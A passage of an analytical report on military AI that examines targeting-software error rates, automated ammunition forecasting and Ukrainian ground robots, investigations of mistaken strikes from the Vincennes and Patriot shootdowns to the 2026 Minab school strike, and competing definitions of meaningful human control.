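| | What the machine decided | What the person saw, and for how long | Were wrong attacks counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta and Avengers | Which objects in the video to flag | The video and its source; time unknown | Hits counted, wrong targets not published |
| Terminal guidance | How to reach a target the pilot chose | Live video until the link fails | A few units reported misses |
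| Hornet | Reportedly, which target to attack in an area | Unclear | No published count |
| Lavender | Reportedly, whom to list as a militant | Often little beyond the target's sex; about 20 seconds | Reportedly a sample, about 10% wrong |
| Maven in Iran | Which information and possible targets to put forward | Not public | No published overall count |

The last column is the weakest in every row, and the only error rate for target selection comes from anonymous officers whose army denies their account. Outside observers also never see the recommendations that reviewers rejected. If an army attacked 900 of 1,000 recommended targets, its reviewers might have stopped 100 mistakes or rejected 100 valid targets, and observers could not tell which from the strikes.

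Outsiders also cannot know what would have happened without the software. Tired analysts working from paper maps can also misidentify a house, and an army with fewer targets might have used larger bombs on each. Delta comes closest to having the records needed to answer this, with 820,000 reports on the results of attacks in a single year. Ukraine has shared battlefield data with allies to train better software, and it could also let them use that data to count targeting mistakes.

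## Automated supply: planning software and delivery robots

Ukraine's ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, most of them simple supply runs, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). People usually drive these robots by remote control. The software that decides what to send, and to whom, gets less attention but could affect command much more, because a battalion without shells can't attack even if ordered to.

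### Forecasting a day's ammunition

Supply software uses vehicle data on fuel and engine temperature, gun crews' reports of rounds fired, and the plan for the next few days to estimate what each unit will need. It also predicts breakdowns. If trucks whose gearboxes run hot tend to fail within a week, it can order a new gearbox for a truck whose gearbox has just started to run hot. The most automated version, self-deploying logistics, sends supplies forward before a unit asks for them.

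Suppose the software forecasts that an artillery battalion will fire 600 shells tomorrow. If the errors in its past forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 shells, about two-thirds of those forecasts were within 100 shells of the number fired. The battalion then needs 765 shells (600 + 1.65 × 100), including a margin of 165 for error, for a 95% chance of having enough for the day.

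An enemy attack might raise the battalion's needs to 900 shells. Firing steadily, its guns would run out after about twenty hours, and the fires officer in the farm strike might have only the rocket launcher left. If the day is quiet and the guns fire 400, then 365 shells remain. They weigh about 16 tonnes and took up truck space that another unit may have needed, and the crews must hide them or load them back onto trucks whenever the guns move.

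Shortages also distort the records. On the day the battalion needed 900 shells, it logged 765 fired because that was all it had. Software that learns from the log will underestimate the shells needed for the next attack too, unless the army also records the fire missions that the battalion had to refuse.

More accurate forecasts allow smaller margins. With a standard deviation of 50, the battalion would need only about 83 spare shells, which would free trucks for other loads. But the margin also protects against events missing from past data, such as a new kind of enemy attack.

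### DART and predictive supply

The US military has used AI to plan transport since 1991. A 1989 exercise had exposed bottlenecks in its support systems, and DARPA funded research into planning software. Programmers built a prototype of the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, in eight weeks, in time for the Gulf War. Planners used it to work out how to move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia. DART quickly checked whether the available transport could carry out a plan, so planners could change the plan and check it again.

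According to a widely repeated estimate, DART had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI research in thirty years. The estimate depends on a guess about what the planners would have spent without DART, but they clearly found it useful. Their problem was also easier than the one today's software is meant to solve. They knew what they had to move, and Iraq did little to stop the ships. Today's software has to predict needs such as how many shells a battalion will fire, which depends partly on the enemy.

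In 2024 Rob Watts, deputy director of the US Army's team for supply under attack, described a more ambitious tool that would prompt planners to start moving ammunition to an island today because the journey takes ten days, C4ISRNET reported. The margin such a forecast needs depends on whether the daily errors are related. If they were unrelated in the example, they would partly cancel, and about 520 shells on top of the 6,000 would be enough for ten days. If one enemy offensive raised consumption every day, the errors would add up, and the margin would have to be about 1,650.

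The Army demonstrated parts of this at Project Convergence in 2022, where soldiers collected sensor data from their equipment and supply specialists used software to decide in seconds what support a battalion needed from its brigade. Major General Michelle Donahue, who described the demonstration, gave no error rate. Watts also promised answers within minutes about how much fuel units in three places have. An army could measure accuracy fairly easily by comparing each forecast with what the unit used and what it had to go without.

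### 31,000 missions a month

Ukraine provides much better evidence on delivery robots. They take over where cars and trucks become too vulnerable to drones, usually for the last few kilometres to the front. The figures below come from KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month* (2026) and *112,000 missions since start of year* (2026), and from the Kyiv Independent. All rely on official counts.

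| Month | Recorded missions |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | fewer than 3,000 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| July 2026 | 19,940 |
| August 2026 | 25,143 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

Record-keeping alone cannot explain growth this large, but the counts make the robots look more effective than they are. Units earn points for successful missions, as they do for confirmed hits, and exchange them for new equipment. Crews therefore have a reason to split one load into two trips and no similar reason to record a failure. OKDIARIO's *Tras el récord de 17.000 misiones completadas en junio* (2026) notes that the ministry's announcement for June left out lost robots, failed missions and distances.

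Tonnage is a better measure of what reaches the troops. Robots in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users, delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later, according to Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. The later figure is about ten tons a day, which one heavy truck could carry if it could reach the front. The Artan special operations unit delivered 41 tonnes in the whole summer of 2026. It also rescued 45 troops, and its robots travelled 4,258 kilometres, but the unit didn't disclose how many robots it used, according to London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026).

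Small robots are also much better suited to carrying food, water, batteries and rifle ammunition to a few soldiers in a dugout than to supplying artillery shells. According to DW, they can carry 200 to 700 kilograms. A standard 155 mm shell weighs about 45 kilograms, so the smallest robot could carry four at a time and would need 192 trips to deliver the 765 shells for the battalion in the example.

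The robots' value is clearest in evacuation. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders sent a robot to evacuate a wounded soldier along a route they judged too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. It took 12 hours to cover roughly 12 kilometres each way. A drone hit it and the operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. Bidochko also describes a man trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His rescuers could hardly have justified sending seven human crews to reach him, but they lost six robots trying, and the seventh brought him back.

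Ukraine's General Staff claims that robots have cut casualties by up to 30%, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. This claim is harder to assess than a single rescue because units made many other changes to how they fought over the same period.

### Losses

A company commander said in an interview relayed by NV (2026) that a supply robot now lasts three or four missions near Kupiansk but might last 15 to 20 in quieter areas. A robot-unit commander quoted in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026) gives the same figure for Kupiansk and says robots used to last 12 to 15 missions. At the current Kupiansk rate, roughly one trip in every three or four ends with the loss of the robot.

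These lifespans help explain why units are short of robots despite large orders. Ukraine had signed contracts for more than 22,000 by August, almost twice the total for all of 2025, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). That is about 1,800 a month if spread over a year. At October's rate of missions, each robot would have to last about 17 trips for these purchases to replace the losses. The estimate leaves out repairs, older robots and those units buy with their points, but it suggests that a fleet of robots that each last three or four trips would soon run out.

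### Most robots still have a driver

The ministry's monthly counts don't separate robots that steer themselves from those a person steers. OKDIARIO reports that an operator usually drives from a shelter, watching through the robot's cameras. Hills, buildings, trees and trenches can cut the signal, and the robot may then stop with a wounded soldier aboard. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advised the defence minister, called communication the most important and most difficult part. Developers are working on signal relays and on robots that can do more by themselves.

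Delivery by robot is slow. One Ukrainian unit's Termit robot made 18 supply trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a trip, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute article, drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013 and once needed almost forty minutes to get it down a shallow ravine. None of its four cameras showed what was directly under the tracks. When his team lost the signal, the team leader had to walk to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

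Remote control saves lives more than it saves labour, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out, because the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. Ukrainian brigades also need workshops of ten to twelve people to repair and modify their uncrewed vehicles. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, expects robots to cut the need for frontline infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026. He could be right even if the army needs as many people as before, because many would have moved from trenches to control rooms and workshops.

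### American and European programmes

*The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025), a review for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a much slower effort in the United States. In 2017 the Army tested four robots meant to carry 1,000 pounds of equipment for a nine-soldier squad. It chose one model in 2018, and the manufacturer had delivered 16 by 2022. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, though most were probably simpler and built to be expendable.

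The Army also began fitting trucks with robotic driving kits in 2017, so that several could follow one with a human driver. In mid-2025 two companies were still building prototypes for a successor programme covering 41 trucks. The Army planned to start fielding another new truck in 2028, which would have sensors to prepare it for self-driving but would not be fully autonomous. Its October 2026 guidance is more ambitious because it includes autonomous resupply boats by fiscal 2028.

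Luber and Navas mainly blame slow purchasing, and want the Pentagon to stop buying ground vehicles that can't be made autonomous. Luber previously worked on bids at Anduril, which sells autonomous systems. The technical problems they list are a reason to go more slowly. Self-driving vehicles do well on roads and prepared ground but still struggle with rubble, mud and soft soil. The radar and laser sensors that help them detect their surroundings also emit signals that an enemy can pick up. Luber and Navas also report a "one robot, two soldiers" problem in field experiments, where running the robot took more people than it replaced.

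Self-driving is closer to working on the long road from the depot, where trucks can carry artillery shells by the ton, than on the last few kilometres, where it could save the most drivers' lives and where jamming makes remote control unreliable. An army could reasonably automate the long road trip first, but its experience would probably differ from Ukraine's.

Europe's best-known carrier is THeMIS, a tracked robot from the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. In *NATO’s Crystal Arrow factors in Ukrainian UGV lessons as European interest grows*, Shephard Media expected Ukraine to have more than 150 in service by the end of the year. Britain has an autonomous-supply programme called Project THESEUS.

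### Who gets the shells

Suppose two artillery battalions each have the forecast from the earlier example, so each needs 765 shells to be fairly sure of lasting the day. The brigade can move only 1,200 tonight. It could send 600 to each battalion, or 765 to one and 435 to the other. If the two battalions' needs vary independently, the chances are roughly as follows.

| Shells sent | Both last the day | Only one does | Neither does |
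|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 600 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 765 and 435 | 5% | 90% | 5% |

On average, one battalion lasts the day under either plan, so a program told to supply as many battalions as possible would rate both plans equally. But the choice matters to the commander. She needs the uneven split if she wants to attack at one crossing with reliable artillery support, but may prefer the even one if she must hold two crossings and losing either would be a disaster. Whoever writes the program's rule for choosing between equally rated plans therefore limits how she can attack before she starts planning.

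Rules that keep a human in the loop for attacks don't cover this decision. Giving every robot a driver doesn't help either, because the driver controls the route after someone else has chosen the cargo and destination. To control the outcome, a person has to see the ranking while there is still time to change it and know how each delivery affects the plan.

A bad ranking is also harder to notice than a bad strike, because its only effect may be that an attack never takes place, whereas a strike leaves a wreck that someone can inspect. The battalion knows it is short of shells, but not that the shells went to a unit that didn't need them. The brigade's supply officer could find out if her screen shows which units will go short as well as the recommended order. Even then, automation bias could lead her to accept a list that looks sensible.

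Self-deploying logistics also removes the check that requests provide. A captain who asks for 200 mortar bombs and gets 100 knows somebody cut his order and can object. If the software sends 100 without a request, he may assume the army had no more. Armies could keep requests as a way to correct the forecast, and could test supply officers by planting a few bad rankings in exercises.

In Ukraine, shortages already limit commanders' options in this way, although people do the ranking. The company commander near Kupiansk said his unit was converting machine-gun robots into supply carriers and had to give up some fire-support missions as a result. He knew what he was giving up, but if software at a higher headquarters had assigned the robots, he might have learned only that none were available.

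Ukraine's points scheme also ranks units by formula, without AI. Troops had used it to order almost 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of ground robots by August. That would buy about 4,000 at the average price implied by *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). The scheme sensibly gets robots to crews that use them, but a brigade holding an important road may earn fewer points than a busier one elsewhere. The central contracts can be used to correct this if someone checks for such shortfalls.

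Robots can also give junior officers more freedom. Bidochko reports that officers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps say ground robots reduce paperwork and let subordinates decide how to carry out the commander's intent. This is plausible when a company has its own robots and can resupply a position without asking a higher headquarters for a vehicle. The company would have less freedom if a central program assigned every load.

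### Is supply the safe place to start?

Several of the forecasters discussed earlier expect AI to succeed in supply before it succeeds in combat. There is a good case for starting with supply, because a wrong delivery usually wastes a trip rather than killing civilians, and the next delivery can correct it. The army also learns within a day or two how much ammunition a unit used, whereas it may never learn what a shell hit. Before letting the software send any supplies, the army can run it alongside human planners for months and compare their errors.

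This case is weaker when an enemy interferes with the data. Suppose an intruder lowers the battalion's forecast from 600 shells to 450. With the old margin of 165, the battalion still receives 615, enough for an average day. If the army had trusted the better software and cut the margin to 83, the battalion would get 533 and probably run short. The smaller margin thus makes the army more vulnerable to false forecasts. An enemy might not need to break in. Watts wants the forecasts to include intelligence about threats, so a convincing feint could draw shells to the wrong island. Reading the data could be as useful to an enemy as changing it, since a sudden flow of ammunition to one battalion suggests where the next attack will come.

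The vehicles are also targets. A Ukrainian commander told DW that the Russians hunt his brigade's supply robots, and Ukraine does the same to Russia's. Ukraine's defence ministry claims to have hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the General Staff's count since 2022 is only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Some robots may have been hit more than once, or damaged without being destroyed. Losing a robot is far better than losing a driver, but a robot that visits the same dugout every night can lead a drone to the people inside.

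Supply robots are also easy to turn into weapons. A Ukrainian unit commander, speaking to the same interviewer as the officer near Kupiansk, said his men can convert an assault robot into a carrier in about two hours by swapping modules. They can presumably swap them back. In January 2026 the 3rd Assault Brigade released video of a robot loaded with 12 anti-tank mines attacking a building where Russian troops were sheltering. Russian sources reported 28 armed Ukrainian robots in one assault near Lyman, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*.

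Such missions are still a small share of the total. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. But if developers succeed in making carriers that steer themselves despite jamming, units will be able to put mines or machine guns on them too. An army that approves self-steering only for supply would therefore need to retest it, and decide who selects the target, before a unit arms the carriers.

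## Investigations of mistaken attacks

Inquiries into mistaken attacks provide some of the best evidence of how people and software fail together, because investigators can compare recorded data with the crew's memories. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that the ship's system had tracked correctly. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the batteries' screens showed incoming missiles. Much less is public about two recent American strikes, one on a school in Iran and one in western Iraq, and nobody has shown that software caused either mistake.

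### Two Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery defends an area against aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies each object the radar tracks, mainly from its speed, height and path. MIT Technology Review explains that operators see the result as an icon on a screen, while the system sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. This exchange is called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires by itself unless an operator stops it.

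Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target. The Tornado didn't answer the IFF query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, reported by The Register (2004).

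According to the ministry's summary, the crew had little reason to doubt the icon. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little training time on false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

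On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the screen showed a ballistic missile, probably a false track. According to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written a history of autonomous weapons, headquarters told the battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody there had given a separate order to shoot.

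A human was in the loop when the Tornado was lost. The operator who approved the shot could have refused, but almost all the information she might have based a refusal on came from the same system. When the other aircraft was lost, humans were at best on the loop, and the crew may not have realised that getting ready to fire and firing had become the same step.

### Three explanations for the same mistake

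According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's IFF equipment and said the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British report also found an IFF failure, but added that the American troops were inexperienced and relied heavily on technology. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the whole Patriot force and concluded that the system had too much autonomy. SpaceNews reported that the board wanted operators to play a larger part in choosing targets.

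All three explanations can be right. A crew that follows procedure can still shoot down a friendly aircraft if the procedure is to trust the software. But the explanations lead to different remedies. If the transponder was the problem, the air force should repair its transponders, and the Patriot doesn't need to change.

The Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which Iraq never managed. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot batteries, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many chances for error, a failure rate far below one in 10,000 could still produce a few disasters.

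The same record looks much worse when measured by what the Patriots shot down. They appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, and they also shot down two friendly aircraft. Two of the 11 objects they hit, or 18%, were friendly. As in the earlier farmland calculation, harmless objects far outnumbered real targets.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the human factors behind the shootdowns. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led an internal Army effort to learn from them. He writes that tests had already shown that the software sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles, but that neither the Army nor the developers had done enough about it. The Army had automated the operators' work without considering how this would affect their performance. It then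 trained them largely through drills that taught them what buttons to press but gave them little practice at judging whether the system was right.

An Army briefing from July 2003 supports Hawley on training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the Army had for 12 years taught the officers who control Patriot fire to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley's main lesson is that supervising an automatic system takes more expertise than running it by hand, because the operator has little to do while it works and then has to recognise an unusual failure within seconds.

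### The *Vincennes*: good data, bad reading

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner as it climbed and received its civilian IFF code. Crew members came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

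The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the ship's recordings. It found that Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time his crew told him that the aircraft was descending, but the recordings showed it climbing through about 12,000 feet. Someone also reported a military IFF code. The operator had probably left his IFF equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it.

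Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had led the crew to fit what they saw to the attack they expected. The *Vincennes* case is therefore a counterexample to the idea that more human control always means fewer wrong attacks. Rogers controlled the outcome by almost any standard, since he could have held fire and his system's data would have supported that decision.

More automation might have saved the airliner if it had helped the crew read the data. Software could have compared successive altitudes and displayed the word "climbing", or checked the track against the flight timetable. Instead, sailors had to work out whether the plane was climbing from changing numbers on their consoles during a battle. *Machine Failing* (2024) therefore treats the shootdown as a failure of software development and purchasing as well as of the crew. Such automation would have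 checked the crew's assessment of the target and left the decision to fire to Rogers, so the case for it is not a case for letting the ship fire by itself.

The mistake was avoidable, since another American captain, Commander David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, saw the same aircraft on radar and judged that it was no threat. His ship had less advanced equipment, but this doesn't show that simpler equipment is safer, because he was also not in a gun battle at the time.

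### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the toll at 165 or more. The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, which missiles struck at about the same time.

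The Pentagon's full findings are still secret. Within days of the strike, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced an inquiry led by a general from outside Central Command, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October, Hegseth's advisers told staff they intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have released it since.

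The evidence that the target data was old is strong. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026), the *New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found this, and officials told other reporters the same. Outsiders can check part of the evidence in commercial satellite images, which show that builders had walled the school off from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings.

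An American analyst looking at pictures of the site noticed changes as early as 2019, seven years before the attack, and recorded them, which shows that a person could catch this error from the pictures. The analyst's remarks never reached the people planning the strike because they went into a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

The software's part is less certain. There is no public evidence that an algorithm misclassified an image of the school as a barracks. People had classified the site as military years earlier, when it was still in military use. Planners entered it into the Maven Smart System with the old label, along with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated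 information. It isn't clear why they expected this.

Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. The officials have better access to the evidence, but they are anonymous, and the public can't compare their account with the report. Later articles that repeat the finding of over-reliance, including the one in The Straits Times, cite the same Bloomberg News reporting, so they don't confirm it independently. Earlier in the year, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role in the strike unclear.

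Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow. It contends that AI may not have created the bad intelligence, but that it brought this intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer chances to check it. Officials' accounts fit this argument. Staff used to spend hours preparing target lists, and Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes before this war. Staff may have spent some of those hours examining sites closely enough to notice a football pitch. But the old label had survived for years before the war, so a slower process might also have missed the error.

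The lack of time was partly a choice, because the administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise the 1,000 or so targets. As a rough estimate, spending an hour comparing each of 1,000 sites with recent images would have taken 1,000 hours, which nine analysts working 12-hour days could have finished in under ten days. Planners could have done this checking before the war.

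Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Their reviews weren't mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike may have been a war crime (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). It found that the United States hadn't done everything feasible to verify the target. This finding is about the checks people were required to make, and it holds whether or not software contributed.

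### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in western Iraq. The blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away, and his brother identified the remains.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with the *Independent*, traces what American officials have said about the case. Later that February, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify the targets: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, and in January 2025 the Air Force's chief of staff signed a letter of condolence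 to the family. The letter didn't mention how the military had chosen the target.

When reporters asked whether AI had caused the mistake, a spokesperson first said that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. If the second answer is right, the first is weak evidence that AI was not involved, because investigators could easily miss AI use that nobody had recorded.

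Officials have acknowledged using AI to help find targets that night and have separately acknowledged killing a civilian. No official has acknowledged that AI helped select the car or that it caused al-Rawi's death. The admission of the death is also less clear than it seems because, according to an older Airwars record, a US report counted two civilian deaths without stating whether they were in Iraq or in a strike in Syria the same day.

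Computer vision might also have worked correctly. If the car was a lawful target, the mistake was failing to notice al-Rawi beside it or accepting the risk to him, and a better vehicle detector would not have saved him. The detector might matter a great deal if the car was the wrong one. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like western Iraq's when weather changes the landscape, but that figure doesn't establish whether this image was misclassified.

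The military's own reviews are unlikely to settle such questions. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, which are mainly meant to determine whether a strike hurt civilians. None so far has examined the technology used to choose the target, so software errors by American forces could kill many people without any assessment identifying software as a cause.

### What the screens left out

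In several of these cases, people saw a conclusion without the detail that might have made them doubt it. The Patriot icon didn't show how loosely the Tornado fitted the description of a missile. The *Vincennes* consoles showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Maven's users seem to have worked from a label that was years out of date, and may not have seen when it was last checked. In the farm strike, the fires officer would need to know that the label "howitzer" came from a single blurred frame, or that the radar record was from the previous day.

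Sometimes the mistake enters even earlier, when the equipment is set up. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, includes the case of an Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar, so the airliner appeared to be coming from another direction. A display can't reveal that kind of error, but a second, independent sensor might. Practice with deliberately misaligned equipment might also have led the crew to check the alignment.

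Short deadlines made these mistakes harder to avoid, but more time helps only if people have another source of information to consult. The Patriot crew could have made better use of its minute to decide with a working link to headquarters. In laboratory studies, people also often defer to a machine that has no better information than they do, so telling crews to be sceptical probably isn't enough.

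### What changed afterwards

After the *Vincennes* incident, the Navy funded years of research into decisions under stress, which produced clearer displays and new ways to train teams. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted better IFF, shared data from different sensors, and more control for operators. The IFF problems were already well known from exercises. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board as "puzzled" that they had never led to a "robust fix".

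The Army reportedly sped up work on a system for tracking friendly forces, and it changed some of the Patriot's software and procedures. Looking back in 2017, Hawley was much less satisfied with training. Deep expertise takes years to build, but the Army reassigns soldiers quickly and has to train each new crew.

Even the remedies an army adopts may not last. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts misidentified their target. The Biden administration responded by building up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which Hegseth cut before the war with Iran.

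After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This is a sensible use of software, since a program can check the date on every entry. But some staff had wrongly believed that Maven would warn them about bad data, and the new functions give them more reason to believe it. The Pentagon could test this by planting outdated entries in exercises.

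A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final Minab report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion. But the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, so it could delay the deadline by leaving the report unfinished.

The easiest remedy for cases like al-Rawi's is a record of which software contributed to each target. The US agency that runs Project Maven has created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. If such a notice had stayed attached to the target until the strike, Central Command could have answered the reporters' question in minutes.

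### The mistakes nobody investigated

Armies usually investigate only the disasters they can't ignore. These cases killed airmen from friendly forces, airline passengers and schoolchildren. An army may never investigate a mistaken strike on a farmer's van, especially if it has recorded the van as a destroyed howitzer.

Investigators also work for institutions with their own interests to protect. *Machine Failing* recounts that after the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot was classified, so outsiders had only a summary.

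The largest gap in the public findings is the number of errors that people prevented. If Patriot crews in 2003 saw 22 friendly aircraft displayed as missiles and shot down two, they caught 91% of the system's errors. If they saw only two and fired at both, they caught none. The findings are consistent with either case, but the two would justify very different amounts of trust in human review. An army could measure how many errors its crews catch by logging every refused recommendation and later checking what the object was, much as airlines collect reports of near misses.

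## What human control means and what the rules require

Most governments say that people must stay in control of attacks, but they disagree about what that requires. One case helps to compare the main standards. An officer spends an hour reviewing targets that software has found and ranked, and she approves forty of them, which leaves an average of at most 90 seconds for each. In the farmland example, about 7 of the forty would be wrong if she caught 90% of the software's false positives and about 21 if she caught half, but the log would look the same in both cases.

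### Four standards and forty approvals

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and is named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. In 2013 it urged the British government to require such control over each attack. It proposed that the people responsible have enough information about the target and its surroundings, that an attack begin only with a deliberate human act, and that someone be accountable for the result.

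The officer performs the deliberate act forty times. Whether she has enough information depends on what she can do from her screen. If she can open the drone video, see when the drone took it and message the crew, 90 seconds may be enough to check a howitzer in an empty field. That is hardly enough time to check vehicles beside a house, because she also needs to find out who is inside. Article 36 left "meaningful" largely undefined. This probably helped the phrase spread, because governments could endorse it without agreeing on how much information is enough.

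Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers then at Delft University of Technology, offered a more exact definition with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under "tracking", the whole system, including its people, must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A family walking into the farmyard is a reason to hold fire, so their arrival must be able to stop the strike. Under "tracing", at least one identifiable person among those who design or use the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

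The forty approvals could fail both conditions. If the pictures on the officer's screen are ten minutes old, the system may not respond when the family arrives. She may not know that the software confuses slurry tankers with guns, and the engineer who does know may be unaware that a brigade is using it over farmland. A system with no approvals could meet both conditions if it reliably held fire when civilians appeared and the commander who switched it on understood it. Under this definition, then, human approval is neither sufficient nor necessary for control. Whether a system meets the definition is also hard to verify from a written procedure, so an army would have to test it, for example by sending people into the yard during an exercise and seeing whether the strike stops.

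The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has asked states since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects and those that target people. It repeated that call after treaty talks in November 2026, Anews reports. For other autonomous weapons, it wants restrictions including limits on the types of target and the area and duration of use, and it wants a person to be able to step in.

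These limits are meant for weapons that select targets without human intervention, so they wouldn't apply to the officer's network, where she approves the targets. They could still help her a great deal. Suppose the brigade restricts the software to an area where one object in ten is a lawful target, instead of one in a hundred. If she still misses half of the false positives, three or four of her forty approvals will be wrong instead of 21. The brigade would lose some real targets outside the area, but the improvement wouldn't depend on how tired she was.

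The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every context. The primer adds that human judgment means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

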